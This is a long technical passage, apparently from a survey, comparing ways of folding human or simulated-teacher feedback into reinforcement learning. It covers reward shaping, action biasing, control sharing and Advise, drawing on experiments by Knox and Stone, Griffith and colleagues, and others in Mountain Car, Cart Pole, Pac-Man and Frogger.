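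The penalty has to be large enough, too. A blocked action leaves the agent where it was, so its value to the learner is the penalty plus γV*(s). This is less than V*(s) only if the penalty is below (1 − γ)V*(s). In a task where every step has a negative reward, V* is negative. If V*(s) = −60 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of −0.5 is too mild, and the agent maximizes its return by repeating the blocked action forever.

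### Crediting an action that never happened

A learner is not informed when the program prunes its action, but this does not mislead it, because the penalty is attached to the action the program is meant to discourage. If the program instead replaces the action without informing the learner, the learner attributes the substitute's results to the action it proposed.

Suppose action a leads into a pit and gives a reward of −200, action b is safe and gives a reward of 1, and an overseer replaces a with b in 99 cases out of 100. When the learner chooses a, its average return is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so a fatal mistake looks like a minor one. With a perfect overseer, a looks as good as b. These values are correct while the overseer is present but become badly wrong once it leaves.

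Given a record of the executed action, an off-policy learner such as Q-learning still learns nothing about a, but it learns correctly about b. The record is not enough for an on-policy learner.

Suppose a policy trained with REINFORCE chooses action a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1, and the overseer always substitutes b, for a return of 1. If the agent has no record of the substitutions, both actions appear to return 1. The average update is therefore zero, and the policy keeps preferring a by nine to one for as long as the overseer intervenes.

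Now suppose the learner receives the record in a task where b returns −1 and a would have returned −10. Every update is for b and every return is negative, so REINFORCE makes b less likely and a more likely, although b is the better action. On its own, the learner would also have sampled a, and the much larger losses would have pushed the policy towards b. Reweighting the data by how likely the policy was to take each action cannot fix this, because a never occurs in the data. A penalty for proposing a, such as the one used in pruning, provides the missing evidence without access to the learner.

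## Experiments with human-reward models trained once and reused

Knox and Stone's experiments from 2010 and 2012 measured how much faster a learner improves with one method than with another, which none of these proofs does. A person trained a human-reward model once, and every method used an unchanged copy of it. This held the quality of the advice constant, so any difference in performance between learners came from the method or its settings, not the trainer.

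### Eight methods in Mountain Car

In 2010 Knox and Stone used SARSA(λ), a version of SARSA that spreads each temporal-difference error over the steps that led up to it. The car could accelerate in either direction or coast. The learner computed each action's value from a separate grid of overlapping bump-shaped functions over the car's position and velocity.

The human-reward models came from two of the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on this task. One model performed near the middle of the 19 and the other performed best. Both predicted approval on a scale from −1 to 1.

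Knox and Stone tuned six settings of SARSA(λ), including the learning rate and discount factor, to maximize total reward over 500 episodes without human help. They did this for two versions of the learner. The optimistic version started with all action values at 0, which is higher than any return the car can get, since every step gives a reward of −1. The pessimistic version started them at about −120, because a good policy takes about 120 steps to reach the goal. They used the tuned settings for all eight methods. Where a method had its own weight or constant, they tried four to six powers of ten and reported the one with the highest cumulative reward.

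Without human advice, the optimistic version collected more reward, so Knox and Stone compared every method with it. But nearly every method that used human advice did better from the pessimistic start. The table gives those results, averaged over at least 30 runs of 500 episodes.

| Method | Use of the human-reward model | Reward over the whole run | Reward in the last 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
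| Action biasing | Added to the action values when choosing | Highest with both models | Practically tied for highest |
| Control sharing | Chooses the action some of the time | Second highest with both models | About equal to action biasing |
| Reward shaping | Added to the reward | Above the unaided learner | Above the unaided learner |
| Q augmentation | Added to the action values when choosing and updating | Above the unaided learner | Above the unaided learner |
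| Pretraining | Action values learn to imitate it before the first episode | Not consistently above the unaided learner | Above the unaided learner |
| State potential | Approval of the best action in a state serves as the state's potential | Small gain with the better model | Marginal gain with one model |
| Extra action | Learner can choose "do what TAMER would do" | Clear gain with the better model, much worse with the typical one | No gain |
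| Extra feature | Added to the inputs from which the learner computes its values | Below the unaided learner with both models | No gain |

Plain reward shaping was thus a success by Knox and Stone's standards, and learners that used it beat the unaided learner on both measures. But a designer with a good human-reward model can also skip reinforcement learning and have an agent choose its actions using the model alone. With the best trainer's model, only action biasing and control sharing collected more reward over the 500 episodes than this model-only agent. A learner with reward shaping eventually drove better than the model-only agent, but it took so many steps to get there that its total reward over the run was no higher.

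The gains in final performance come from values the car learned under the trainer's guidance, not from continued guidance. By episode 400, the fading weight in reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing had dropped to about 0.03% of its starting value, so the car was in effect driving on its own for the last 100 episodes.

Knox and Stone also tested whether the unaided learner just needed more time by giving it 1,000 episodes in each of ten runs. In the last hundred episodes, it took about 103 steps per episode from the optimistic start and 99 from the pessimistic one. Almost all the pessimistic methods that beat it at 500 episodes were already performing better by then than it did after 1,000, so the advice improved performance more than doubling the training time did. They add that the unaided learner may never match those methods, though 1,000 episodes are too few to tell.

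### Why some methods failed

Pretraining, the extra action and the extra feature all change the learner's model of action values before learning starts. Knox and Stone suspect the problem was that they had tuned the learning rate and other settings for the original model, and these may not suit an altered one. If so, the comparison is a little unfair to methods that change the learner's internals, because a designer with that access would normally retune the settings.

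Another weakness of the extra feature is that a linear model multiplies Ĥ(s, a) by the same weight wherever the car is. One surprising step at the bottom of the valley changes that weight and therefore the estimated value of every action in every state.

The state potential failed for a different reason. If the trainer fully approves of the best action both at the bottom of the valley and near the top, both states have a potential of 1, and the car earns no bonus for climbing from one to the other. Knox and Stone conclude that human reward ranks the actions within a state but hardly ranks the states. They acknowledge that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use comparisons between states. The state potential was the only form of reward shaping with a guarantee, yet it had the least influence of the eight methods. The guarantee did not strictly cover the version they tested,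 because the formula they printed leaves out the discount factor and so matches the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe only if γ is 1.

### Starting values that work against the advice

Oddly, the start that was worse for the unaided learner was better for almost every learner with advice. Knox and Stone found the reason by examining how the action values changed, step by step, in the first few episodes.

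A hypothetical state has two actions, with returns of −100 for the first and −110 for the second, held fixed for simplicity. A trainer correctly favors the first action, with Ĥ = 1 for the first and −1 for the second. The learner uses action biasing with a weight of 10 and a learning rate of 0.1.

Both values start at an optimistic 0. The learner compares 0 + 10 with 0 − 10, takes the first action, and lowers that action's value to −10. A second try lowers it to −19 and a third to −27.1. The learner now compares −27.1 + 10 = −17.1 with 0 − 10 = −10 and takes the second action, against the advice. It prefers the bad action because it has tried only the good one and lowered its value. It can correct this only by trying the bad action too, which the advice was supposed to prevent.

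With the pessimistic start, both actions have a value of −120. Taking the first action raises its value to −118, while the second stays at −120. Each further try widens the gap, and after ten tries the first action's value is about −107. Even if the advice stopped after one step, a greedy learner would keep choosing the better action.

Without advice, a learner with low starting values may settle on the first action it tries. Optimistic starting values make a learner try every action, which helps when it has no guidance but wastes time when someone is advising it.

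Starting the values at −120 also gives some protection against a bad trainer. If the advice led to a return of −200, the value of the favored action would fall to −128 and the learner would begin to favor other actions. This works because −120 lies between the returns of good and bad policies, so whoever chose it had to know roughly what return a good policy gets.

Optimistic starting values hurt reward shaping least. It was the only method of the eight whose final performance from the optimistic start was consistently better than the unaided learner's. Knox and Stone do not say why, but a likely reason is that reward shaping changes what the learner learns from each action without keeping it from trying the ones the human disapproved of. Only reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing beat the unaided learner on cumulative reward from both starts.

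Müller and Kudenko found that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the learner's starting values, and in Mountain Car the same holds for methods that act on the choice of action. So even if a method can run without access to the learner, the designer needs to know those values to predict whether it will help. It is less certain how much of the difference comes from the starting values alone, because the two versions of the learner had separately tuned settings and may also have differed in, for example, how often they explored.

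### A second task and a range of weights

The 2010 results came from one task, using the best weight for each method. In 2012 Knox and Stone repeated the Mountain Car tests with the four successful methods and added Cart Pole, in which the learner earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. All learners started from pessimistic values.

The repetition was partly independent, because Knox and Stone had rewritten the programs. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011), an earlier version of the work, describes the changes. The new program used the old records of the two trainers' key presses but assigned credit differently. The old program had made several training examples from each key press, one for every recent time step, while the new one made a single example per time step, combining all the key presses that might refer to it. The resulting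 models performed slightly better than those of 2010.

In both tasks, action biasing and control sharing met all four criteria for full success by beating both the unaided learner and the human-reward model alone on cumulative reward and final performance.

On average over 40 or more runs in Mountain Car, reward shaping and Q augmentation beat the unaided learner on both measures but beat the model only on final performance. Action biasing and control sharing collected significantly more reward over the run than either. In Cart Pole, over runs of 150 episodes, Q augmentation also met all four criteria, but it did significantly worse than action biasing and control sharing. Reward shaping did not significantly change the unaided learner's performance on either measure, even with the best weight that Knox and Stone tried. The model contained useful advice, since the other three methods benefited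 from it, but the learner did not benefit when it received that advice only as reward.

Knox and Stone then varied the weight β, in most cases from 0.001 to 1,000. Designers often have to pick a weight without testing many, so the two compared how badly each method did at its worst weight, how wide its range of helpful weights was, and whether any single weight helped in both tasks. The methods ranked in the same order as before, with action biasing and control sharing ahead of Q augmentation, and reward shaping last.

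This is probably partly because β means something different in each method. In control sharing it is a probability, so at any value of 1 or more the human-reward model chooses every action. In action biasing, a very large β has almost the same effect, because the model's weighted predictions outweigh the differences between action values. Setting β too high is not a serious mistake in either method if it decreases over time. When Knox and Stone later let trainers intervene during learning, they set the maximum β for action biasing to 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in Cart Pole, near the top of the range that had worked.

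Too large a weight does more harm under reward shaping. Each step in Mountain Car has a reward of −1. If the trainer's model predicts an approval of 1 for a good step and the weight β is 2, the step earns −1 + 2 = 1, and the car earns more by rocking in the valley forever than by leaving it. At β = 0.5, the same step earns −0.5, so reaching the goal remains worthwhile, but the advice is weaker. The circling bicycle had the same problem. This can't explain the failure in Cart Pole, where the goal is to prolong the episode, and Knox and Stone offer no specific reason for it.

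### Letting agreement set the weight

A fading weight assumes that the trainer's advice becomes less useful at a steady, predictable rate. Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, replaced the fixed schedule with a weight that depends on how often the trainer and the learner agree. The program keeps the best policies the learner has found so far, along with a separate policy based on the human feedback. It then computes

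w = Σ pᵢ mᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the performance of the learner's policy i and mᵢ is how closely its choices match those of the human policy. Suppose the three best policies have scores of 100, 80 and 60 and agree with the human policy in 90%, 80% and 50% of cases. The weight is (90 + 64 + 30)/240, or about 0.77.

The main test was keepaway, a part of simulated robot soccer. Three players try to keep the ball inside a 20-by-20-meter square while two opponents chase it. Each player sees only part of the field, through noisy readings that arrive every 150 milliseconds, and all three have to learn at the same time. The task is much harder than Mountain Car, with 13 variables instead of two. The learning algorithm was again a form of SARSA(λ), and the measure of performance was how long the team kept the ball.

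Four people with little knowledge of the game gave the feedback, in this case while the players were learning. They gave it at most twice per episode and deliberately made about one signal in ten wrong. Over 20 trials, the teams with feedback kept the ball longer than the unaided team. The best version spread each signal over the preceding moments according to measured human reaction times.

Knox and Stone describe Sridharan's method as action biasing, so the test extends their result to a larger task and to people who make mistakes. But in keepaway, Sridharan compared the method only with the unaided learner, not with reward shaping or control sharing. The result shows that influencing the learner's choice of actions can help in keepaway, but not whether changing its rewards would have helped less.

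Sridharan compared two ways of setting the weight in Tetris, where the learner searched over policies by sampling. The learner cleared significantly more lines with the agreement-based weight than with one that faded between episodes. But the agreement-based weight is low early in training, when the learner most needs help, because even the best policies are poor then and a trainer who is right will often disagree with them. It also requires more access to the learner than a fading weight does, because the program has to store the learner's policies and find out what each would have done.

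### Acting on choices and disturbing the update

Knox and Stone explain the 2012 results by arguing that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update of the action values. Reward shaping, which researchers usually recommend for guiding exploration, does so only through rewards the learner has already received, as in the example of the two levers. Action biasing and control sharing guide the learner immediately and don't change the true reward. Q augmentation affects both the choice and the update, and its results fell in between.

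Two years earlier, they had explained the ranking differently, by whether a method's weight faded smoothly. The three methods with such a weight (reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing) had all done well, and the four worst methods had no fading weight. Both explanations fit the Mountain Car results. In Cart Pole, however, Q augmentation did better with a constant weight than reward shaping did with a fading one. A fading weight is therefore not enough, and influence on the choice of action seems to matter more.

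The second half of the explanation, that disturbing the update hurts performance, has less support. The most direct evidence is that action biasing beat Q augmentation, which uses the same sum to choose actions. But only action biasing had a fading weight, which could also explain the result. Separating the two explanations would require running Q augmentation with a fading weight or action biasing with a constant one. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also disturb the update differently. Reward shaping changes the learner's task for as long as the weight lasts, whereas Q augmentation, being equivalent to look-ahead advice, changes only the learner's starting estimate.

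### How much access the winners need

Unlike control sharing, action biasing requires access to the learner's action values. If agent-agnostic methods were slow because they lack access to the learner's internals, control sharing should have performed much worse than action biasing.

In the 2010 experiments, action biasing collected significantly more reward than control sharing over the whole run, although the two were about equal in the last 100 episodes. Knox and Stone attribute the difference to action biasing's gentler influence. It lets a strong preference in the learner's own values outweigh a weak one in the human-reward model, state by state, whereas control sharing uses either the model or the learner's own policy to choose each action. Weighing the two preferences requires access to the learner's action values, so this looks like a small but real benefit of that access.

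But the comparison gave action biasing an advantage, because Knox and Stone reported it at the best of several weights, while control sharing always started with a probability of 1 that fell by 2% per episode. In 2012 they varied the weight for both methods and found neither clearly better. On this evidence, lacking access to the action values reduced the learner's performance little or not at all, while being confined to the reward channel reduced it considerably, at least in Cart Pole.

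The results for the eight methods of 2010 support the same conclusion. Pretraining and the extra feature require deeper access to the learner than action biasing does, but they ranked far below control sharing and reward shaping. Using access to the learner to influence its choice of action mattered more than having that access, which was no advantage in itself.

Control sharing is not quite agent-agnostic, because the learner must receive the action that was executed. With SARSA this requires only a small code change, since the update already takes the action as an input. A program that needed no access to the learner's internals could switch at random between two programs that Abel and colleagues list, one in which the human picks every action and one in which the agent does. But it would not call the learner on the human's steps, so the learner would learn nothing from those steps and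 would credit their result to its own last action.

Under control sharing, SARSA learns the values of the shared behavior because it is on-policy, but this did no visible harm in these experiments. With the 2010 schedule, the human-reward model chose actions for the equivalent of about 50 of the 500 episodes, nearly all of them early, which left SARSA plenty of time to correct its values. Policy-gradient learners may have more trouble, as the previous section showed, but Knox and Stone did not test any.

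They tested only one base algorithm across both sets of experiments. They wrote in 2010 that they had no reason to expect different results with other algorithms that learn action values, and left the question to later work. Mountain Car and Cart Pole are small tasks that a learner can master alone in a few hundred episodes. In Cart Pole, one of the two authors trained the only human-reward model, and they chose SARSA(λ) settings that traded some performance for stability, which made the unaided learner easier to beat.

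The trainers' models were also worth following. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) retested the four methods with Q-learning and found that the ranking reversed in Cart Pole when about half the feedback was wrong.

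## Experiments with simulated teachers of known accuracy

The reversed ranking that Yu and colleagues found suggests that the best method depends on how often the teacher is right. Experimenters can't easily control how often a person is right, and training with people is slow. In a small Pac-Man game, a training run with a person took Yu and colleagues about an hour and a half on average. Experimenters therefore often replace the person with a program that has access to a good action for each state and labels the learner's actions "right" or "wrong".

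Researchers can set two numbers for a program that simulates a teacher. The likelihood L is the probability that the program labels an action, and the consistency C is the probability that a label is correct. With L = 0.1 and C = 0.8, the program labels about one action in ten, and about four in five of those labels are correct. It can supervise hundreds of runs at that accuracy.

A simulated teacher of known accuracy makes its mistakes at random, but people don't. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) notes that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Cederborg and colleagues built their own simulated teacher from one policy that always won at Pac-Man, and it labeled any other move wrong, even if the move led to a win by another route. The agent did better with labels from people than with labels from this teacher.

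### From labels to a policy

In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, introduced Advise, which turns the labels into a probability that each action is the best one. Suppose the teacher has labeled action a in state s "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If a is the best action, each "right" label is correct and had probability C, while each "wrong" label is a mistake and had probability 1 − C. The probability of these labels is then proportional to C^u (1 − C)^v. If a is not the best action, it is proportional to C^v (1 − C)^u. When both possibilities are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

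P(a is best) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

where Δ = u − v. Only the difference matters, so five "right" labels and three "wrong" ones count the same as two "right" labels alone.

This formula judges each action separately. Griffith and colleagues then assume that the teacher has exactly one best action in mind for each state, so a label for one action is also evidence about the others. If a is the best action, all the others are not, and multiplying the probabilities of their labels gives the teacher's policy:

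π_F(s, a) ∝ C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Dividing every action's score by (1 − C) raised to the sum of Δ over all actions leaves a simpler form:

π_F(s, a) ∝ [C / (1 − C)]^Δ(s, a)

With C = 0.8, the bracket equals 4, so each extra "right" label multiplies an action's probability relative to the other actions by 4, and each extra "wrong" label divides it by 4.

Suppose a state has three actions, and the teacher has labeled "left" correct twice, "up" incorrect once and "down" not at all. The scores are 4² = 16 for left, 4⁻¹ = 0.25 for up and 4⁰ = 1 for down. Dividing each score by their sum, 17.25, gives a teacher's policy of 93% left, 1% up and 6% down.

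The learner also computes action probabilities from the environment reward, and Advise multiplies these by the values derived from the labels. If the learner gives left, up and down probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the products are 3.2, 0.075 and 0.5. After rescaling, the agent goes left 85% of the time, up 2% and down 13%. With more experience, the learner may give down a probability of 99.8% and each of the others 0.1%. With the same labels, the agent then goes down 98% of the time. The teacher's influence thus shrinks as the learner's own evidence grows, without a fading weight β. If C = 0.5, the bracket equals 1 and the labels have no effect.

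### What Advise needs from the learner

The learner in these experiments used the method from *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998), which replaces the single estimate Q(s, a) with a probability distribution. The distribution represents both how good an action seems and how uncertain that estimate is. The learner can choose an action by drawing one random value from each action's distribution and taking the action with the highest draw. The chance of taking an action then equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best. Griffith and colleagues estimated these probabilities by drawing many samples and counting how often each action had the highest value.

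Advise therefore has to read the learner's action probabilities and change its choice of action, but it leaves the reward and the update rule unchanged. If the learner becomes certain too early, its probabilities outweigh the teacher's feedback. Bayesian Q-learning has this fault, so Griffith and colleagues added an exploration parameter and tuned it by hand until the unaided learner did nearly as well as possible. Dearden and colleagues had found that the best selection rule was one that adds the expected benefit of learning more about an action to the action's estimated value. Advise could not use that rule, because it ranks actions without producing the probabilities that Advise multiplies.

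The Bayesian part is not essential, though. Cederborg and colleagues attached Advise to ordinary Q-learning, and so did Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*. In both cases the learner used Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes the choice more random. Multiplying this by the teacher's policy gives

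π(s, a) ∝ exp{[Q(s, a) + τ ln(C / (1 − C)) Δ(s, a)] / τ}

This is action biasing, with the label count Δ in place of Ĥ and a combination weight derived from C. With the values Yamagata and colleagues used, τ = 1.5 and a fixed C of 0.8, each label counts as much as about 2.1 points of return. The match is not exact for the formula Cederborg and colleagues used, which judges each action separately. Advise thus acts on the learner in the same place as action biasing, and its main novelty is how it sets the weight.

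A program outside the learner receives only the action the learner proposes, not the probabilities behind it. It could still reproduce Advise if the learner could make several proposals for the same step. The program would accept each proposal with a probability proportional to π_F(s, a), and the accepted actions would follow the product of the learner's policy and π_F. But in the interface of Abel and colleagues, every call to the learner delivers a new state and reward, so the learner would treat each repeated request as a new step. Reproducing Advise therefore requires a small extension to that interface to allow repeated proposals, but it doesn't require access to the action values.

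### Four methods in Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in two small games. Their version of Pac-Man had a 5-by-5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. The agent earned 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating both. It lost 500 points if the ghost caught it and 1 for every time step. In Frogger, a frog earned 500 points for crossing a 4-by-4 grid with two moving cars and two water hazards, with the same penalties for dying and for time.

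One of the researchers labeled the best action in each state by hand. Advise assumes that each state has only one best action, but some states had several. The researchers changed the games to fit this assumption by taking 10 points off the environment reward for all but one of those actions.

The other three methods need numbers instead of labels, so a "right" label became a reward of r_h and a "wrong" label −r_h, stored in a table H(s, a). A second table, B(s, a), held the combination weight, which rose by 1 with every label for that state and action and fell by 0.001 at every other time step. Unlike the human-reward models of Knox and Stone, these tables don't generalize, so a label in one state has no effect in similar states.

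The results below are cumulative rewards over 300 episodes, taken from learning curves averaged over 500 runs. A score of 0 means the method did as well as the unaided learner, and 1 seems to mean the highest possible reward.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping | Control sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
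| Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The published table has L = 0.1 and C = 1 under "reduced consistency", and L = 1 and C = 0.55 under "reduced frequency", but the text and graphs have them the other way round. The table above keeps the names and swaps the numbers in brackets. The names are probably correct, because Griffith and colleagues call the third column of results, which contains the −2.87, the most extreme case of reduced consistency. A teacher who is never wrong (C = 1) also seems unlikely to do so much damage.

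Advise has the highest average in six of the eight cases. The clearest exception is Pac-Man with moderate feedback, where action biasing (0.25) and reward shaping (0.17) both did better than Advise (0.13). The standard deviations are 0.04, 0.12 and 0.08 respectively, so individual runs overlapped a good deal, but with 500 runs per method even the gap between reward shaping and Advise is unlikely to be chance. Griffith and colleagues suggest that action biasing exaggerates the teacher's influence, and that feedback was frequent enough here for the exaggeration to help. A shorter paper of the same year and title, *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), makes the more modest claim that Advise has "similar performance to the state of the art" but copes better with noisy feedback.

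Action biasing and reward shaping used the same labels, the same kind of table and the same weighting scheme, which makes them the closest comparison between a method that reads the learner's values and one that works outside the learner. Action biasing outperformed reward shaping in all eight cases, but by only 0.05 on average and 0.14 at most. In Knox and Stone's Cart Pole experiment, by contrast, reward shaping had not helped at all.

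Control sharing came last every time, although it had tied for first place in Knox and Stone's 2012 experiments and is the method of choice for influencing a learner's actions almost entirely from outside. The weight given to the teacher probably explains part of the difference. Knox and Stone steadily reduced the teacher's share of control from one episode to the next, whereas here a single label gave the teacher complete control for that state and action, even if later labels contradicted it. Griffith and colleagues also point out that control sharing never uses the teacher's feedback and the learner's own knowledge at the same time. If the teacher has only said that "up" is wrong, the other actions tie for the highest value in H, and control sharing picks one of them without consulting what the learner knows, while action biasing would let the learner's own values decide.

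### Settings tuned for a perfect teacher

Griffith and colleagues tuned r_h by trying 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 with ideal feedback, and kept the best value for the other three conditions. Advise received the true value of C each time. The other methods therefore had to handle an unreliable teacher with settings chosen for a perfect one. Griffith and colleagues reply that they could not have used C to set r_h or the two constants that control B, but they acknowledge that other values might have done better.

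A follow-up experiment tested action biasing with r_h, the weight on feedback, set to 0, 500 and 1,000. With moderate feedback, both of the larger values worked well in both games. With less consistent feedback in Pac-Man, the learner performed far worse at 1,000 than it did unaided, and 0, which ignores the teacher, was best. The right weight therefore depends on how reliable the teacher is. However, the main comparison had used 100, and the follow-up tried nothing between 0 and 500. A value of 1 or 10 might have limited the damage from unreliable labels, so the experiment shows that action biasing needs retuning but not how well it performs once retuned.

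Griffith and colleagues did not repeat the test for control sharing, which ignores r_h, or for reward shaping, which had a different problem. When labels were rare or partly wrong, the reward-shaping agent could move back and forth between squares forever to collect the bonus. In Frogger this happened with any r_h above 1, so they used 1, although winning gives a reward of 500. In Pac-Man the ghost eventually chased the agent out of its loop. They call the reward-shaping results misleading for this reason. A potential-based bonus, which they did not test, would not cause these loops. The loops are therefore a drawback of adding approval to the reward, not of agent-agnostic feedback in general.

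The constants behind B worked poorly in a larger game. Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to 6 by 6 squares with four cars, which has 33,360 states, and ran it 160 times with moderate feedback, for 50,000 episodes each time. Advise still beat the unaided learner, but the other three methods made almost no difference because B faded long before learning was complete. B also rises with every label, even if the labels disagree, so ten "right" and ten "wrong" labels raise it as much as twenty "right" ones. In Advise, opposing labels cancel out.

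Advise has its own setting, the estimate of C. With a true C of 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the labels almost useless, because each label then changes the odds by a factor of only 1.22. It takes about seven such labels to match one at an estimate of 0.8. An estimate of 1 made learning faster in both games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

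### What the reviewers questioned

NIPS, which published *Policy Shaping*, also released the comments of its three reviewers and the researchers' reply. One reviewer thought the games were too easy. Another objected that the label count Δ is itself a value, although the paper claims not to turn feedback into values. Griffith and colleagues replied that Δ never mixes with the learner's own values. This is true of the code they used, but it makes less difference than it seems, because the rule closely matches action biasing under Boltzmann exploration.

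The third reviewer worried about trainers who deliberately change what they reward. For example, to teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. According to the reply, the early labels guide exploration, and the learner's own values take over once the labels stop. But Advise never discards a label. If the trainer has praised an action ten times as a first step, that praise stays in Δ and favors that action until ten "wrong" labels cancel it or the learner becomes very sure that another action is better.

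The same reviewer asked what happens when several actions are equally good. Griffith and colleagues replied that praise for two different actions would still raise the probability of both, though more slowly, and that the formula without the single-action assumption is also available. A third reviewer doubted that the improvement was worth so much additional information, since a teacher who knows the best action in every state could simply demonstrate the task. Griffith and colleagues answered that people often find it easier to criticize an action than to perform the whole task perfectly. However, Advise has its largest lead in the ideal condition, where a demonstration would make most of the learning unnecessary.

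### Working out how reliable a teacher is

Advise needs a value for C, the probability that a label is correct, but nobody knows this value for a real person. Yamagata and colleagues estimate it during learning by comparing the labels with the learner's own experience. Suppose an action has three "right" labels and one "wrong", and the labels and experience together give a 90% probability that the action is the best. The "right" labels are then probably correct, and the new estimate of C is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1)/4 = 0.7. The program uses this estimate to recalculate the 90%, then recalculates C, and repeats until neither changes. It then averages C over the states and actions the learner encounters.

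Eight simulated trainers gave feedback in the small Pac-Man game. Their consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and each labeled about one action in five. Over 200 trials of 2,000 episodes, the estimates of C converged on the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did without feedback or with a fixed C of 0.8 for every trainer. In tests with one trainer at a time, the fixed value severely reduced performance when it was wrong. With the estimate, a trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to reverse the less accurate trainer's labels.

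Abel and colleagues concede that algorithm-specific methods can weight advisers by their reliability, and this version requires deeper access to the learner than Advise does. The estimate uses the learner's action probabilities, and the averaging gives more weight to states with large action values, which works only if those values start near zero. However, a program outside the learner has access to every state, action and reward, so it could train its own value table and use that to estimate the trainers' reliability. This would require more computation but no more experience. Both versions are limited to small tasks because they count labels for each state-action pair.

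### The same methods with ordinary Q-learning

Yu and colleagues dropped the Bayesian learner and compared action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping and Q augmentation on ordinary Q-learning. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes in the small Pac-Man game and 2,000 in Cart Pole, and they averaged results over 20 runs. The combination weight started at 1 and fell in equal steps to 0 by the last episode.

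Their teacher named the best action for the current state instead of labeling the agent's last action. The named action received r_h and all the others received −r_h, with r_h = 10 in most tests. The teacher was a trained Q-learner. Only Q augmentation, the value-based method, had access to its full action values, while the other methods received only the action with the highest value. Any success of Q augmentation could therefore come from better information, though in these tests it mostly performed like reward shaping.

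In Pac-Man with L = 1 and C = 0.55, action biasing and control sharing beat the unaided learner, while reward shaping and Q augmentation only matched it. This agrees with Knox and Stone but not with Griffith and colleagues, whose worst result, −2.87 for control sharing, came from the same game and settings. The two conflicting Pac-Man experiments probably defined C differently. A teacher that chooses between "right" and "wrong" is correct half the time by guessing, so at C = 0.55 its labels contain almost no information. A teacher that names one of four actions is correct only a quarter of the time by guessing. If its mistakes are spread evenly, at C = 0.55 it names the best action with probability 0.55 and each of the others with probability 0.15, a ratio of 3.7. That is nearly as informative as a "right" or "wrong" label with C = 0.8.

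When the teacher gave feedback on only one step in a hundred and was right 80% of the time (C = 0.8), the methods differed little in Pac-Man. In Cart Pole, they all learned at about the same rate, and faster than the learner without feedback. These results suggest that the choice of method matters less when feedback is rare.

The reversal came in Cart Pole with L = 1. The task has only two actions, so at C = 0.5 the teacher's advice is random. All four methods then did much worse than the unaided learner, and control sharing did not converge. At C = 0.51, reward shaping did slightly better than the unaided learner. Yu and colleagues conclude that with error-prone advice, action biasing and control sharing perform far worse than reward shaping and Q augmentation. They report learning curves but no table of numbers. Reward shaping's change from far below the unaided learner to slightly above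 it is surprisingly large for one percentage point of accuracy, and with 20 runs some of it may be chance.

When Yu and colleagues raised r_h from 10 to 100 in Cart Pole, even a few mistakes by the teacher considerably reduced the performance of reward shaping and Q augmentation. They recommend a low r_h for both.

### When acting on the choice does harm

Knox and Stone concluded that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action. Najar and Chetouani repeat this in their survey and add, citing Griffith and colleagues among others, that policy shaping performs better overall than the alternatives. Griffith and colleagues' results support this view for Advise and action biasing but contradict it for control sharing, the most direct method, which lost to reward shaping in all eight cases, including those with a perfect teacher. Reward shaping also beat Advise in Pac-Man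 with moderate feedback.

Yu and colleagues explain the reversal in Cart Pole by noting that methods that follow the teacher's choices also follow the teacher's mistakes. In their description, the agent asks for new advice at every step. With r_h = 10 and a weight of 1, action biasing adds 10 to one action's value and subtracts 10 from the other's. The advice therefore decides the action unless the learner's own values differ by more than 20, which is unlikely in Cart Pole because one wrong push is usually easy to correct. Advice chosen by coin toss would thus make the agent move almost at random until the weight has faded.

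Under reward shaping, the learner's update averages the same advice. At C = 0.51, the better action earns a bonus of 10 on 51% of occasions and a penalty of 10 on 49%, an average of 0.2. Individual bonuses are noisy, but their average favors the better action, and the learner can pick this up over many visits. Learning from the advice this slowly makes reward shaping inefficient with a good teacher, but it also protects the learner from a bad one.

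A method that acts on the choice of action can have the same protection if it averages the advice first. Advise counts labels before using them, and in Pac-Man with C = 0.55 it performed about as well as the unaided learner, while the other three methods did worse. A TAMER model also averages, because it fits one prediction to many key presses. The harm to control sharing in these experiments therefore came at least partly from acting on raw or badly weighted feedback, which a designer could avoid without access to the learner.

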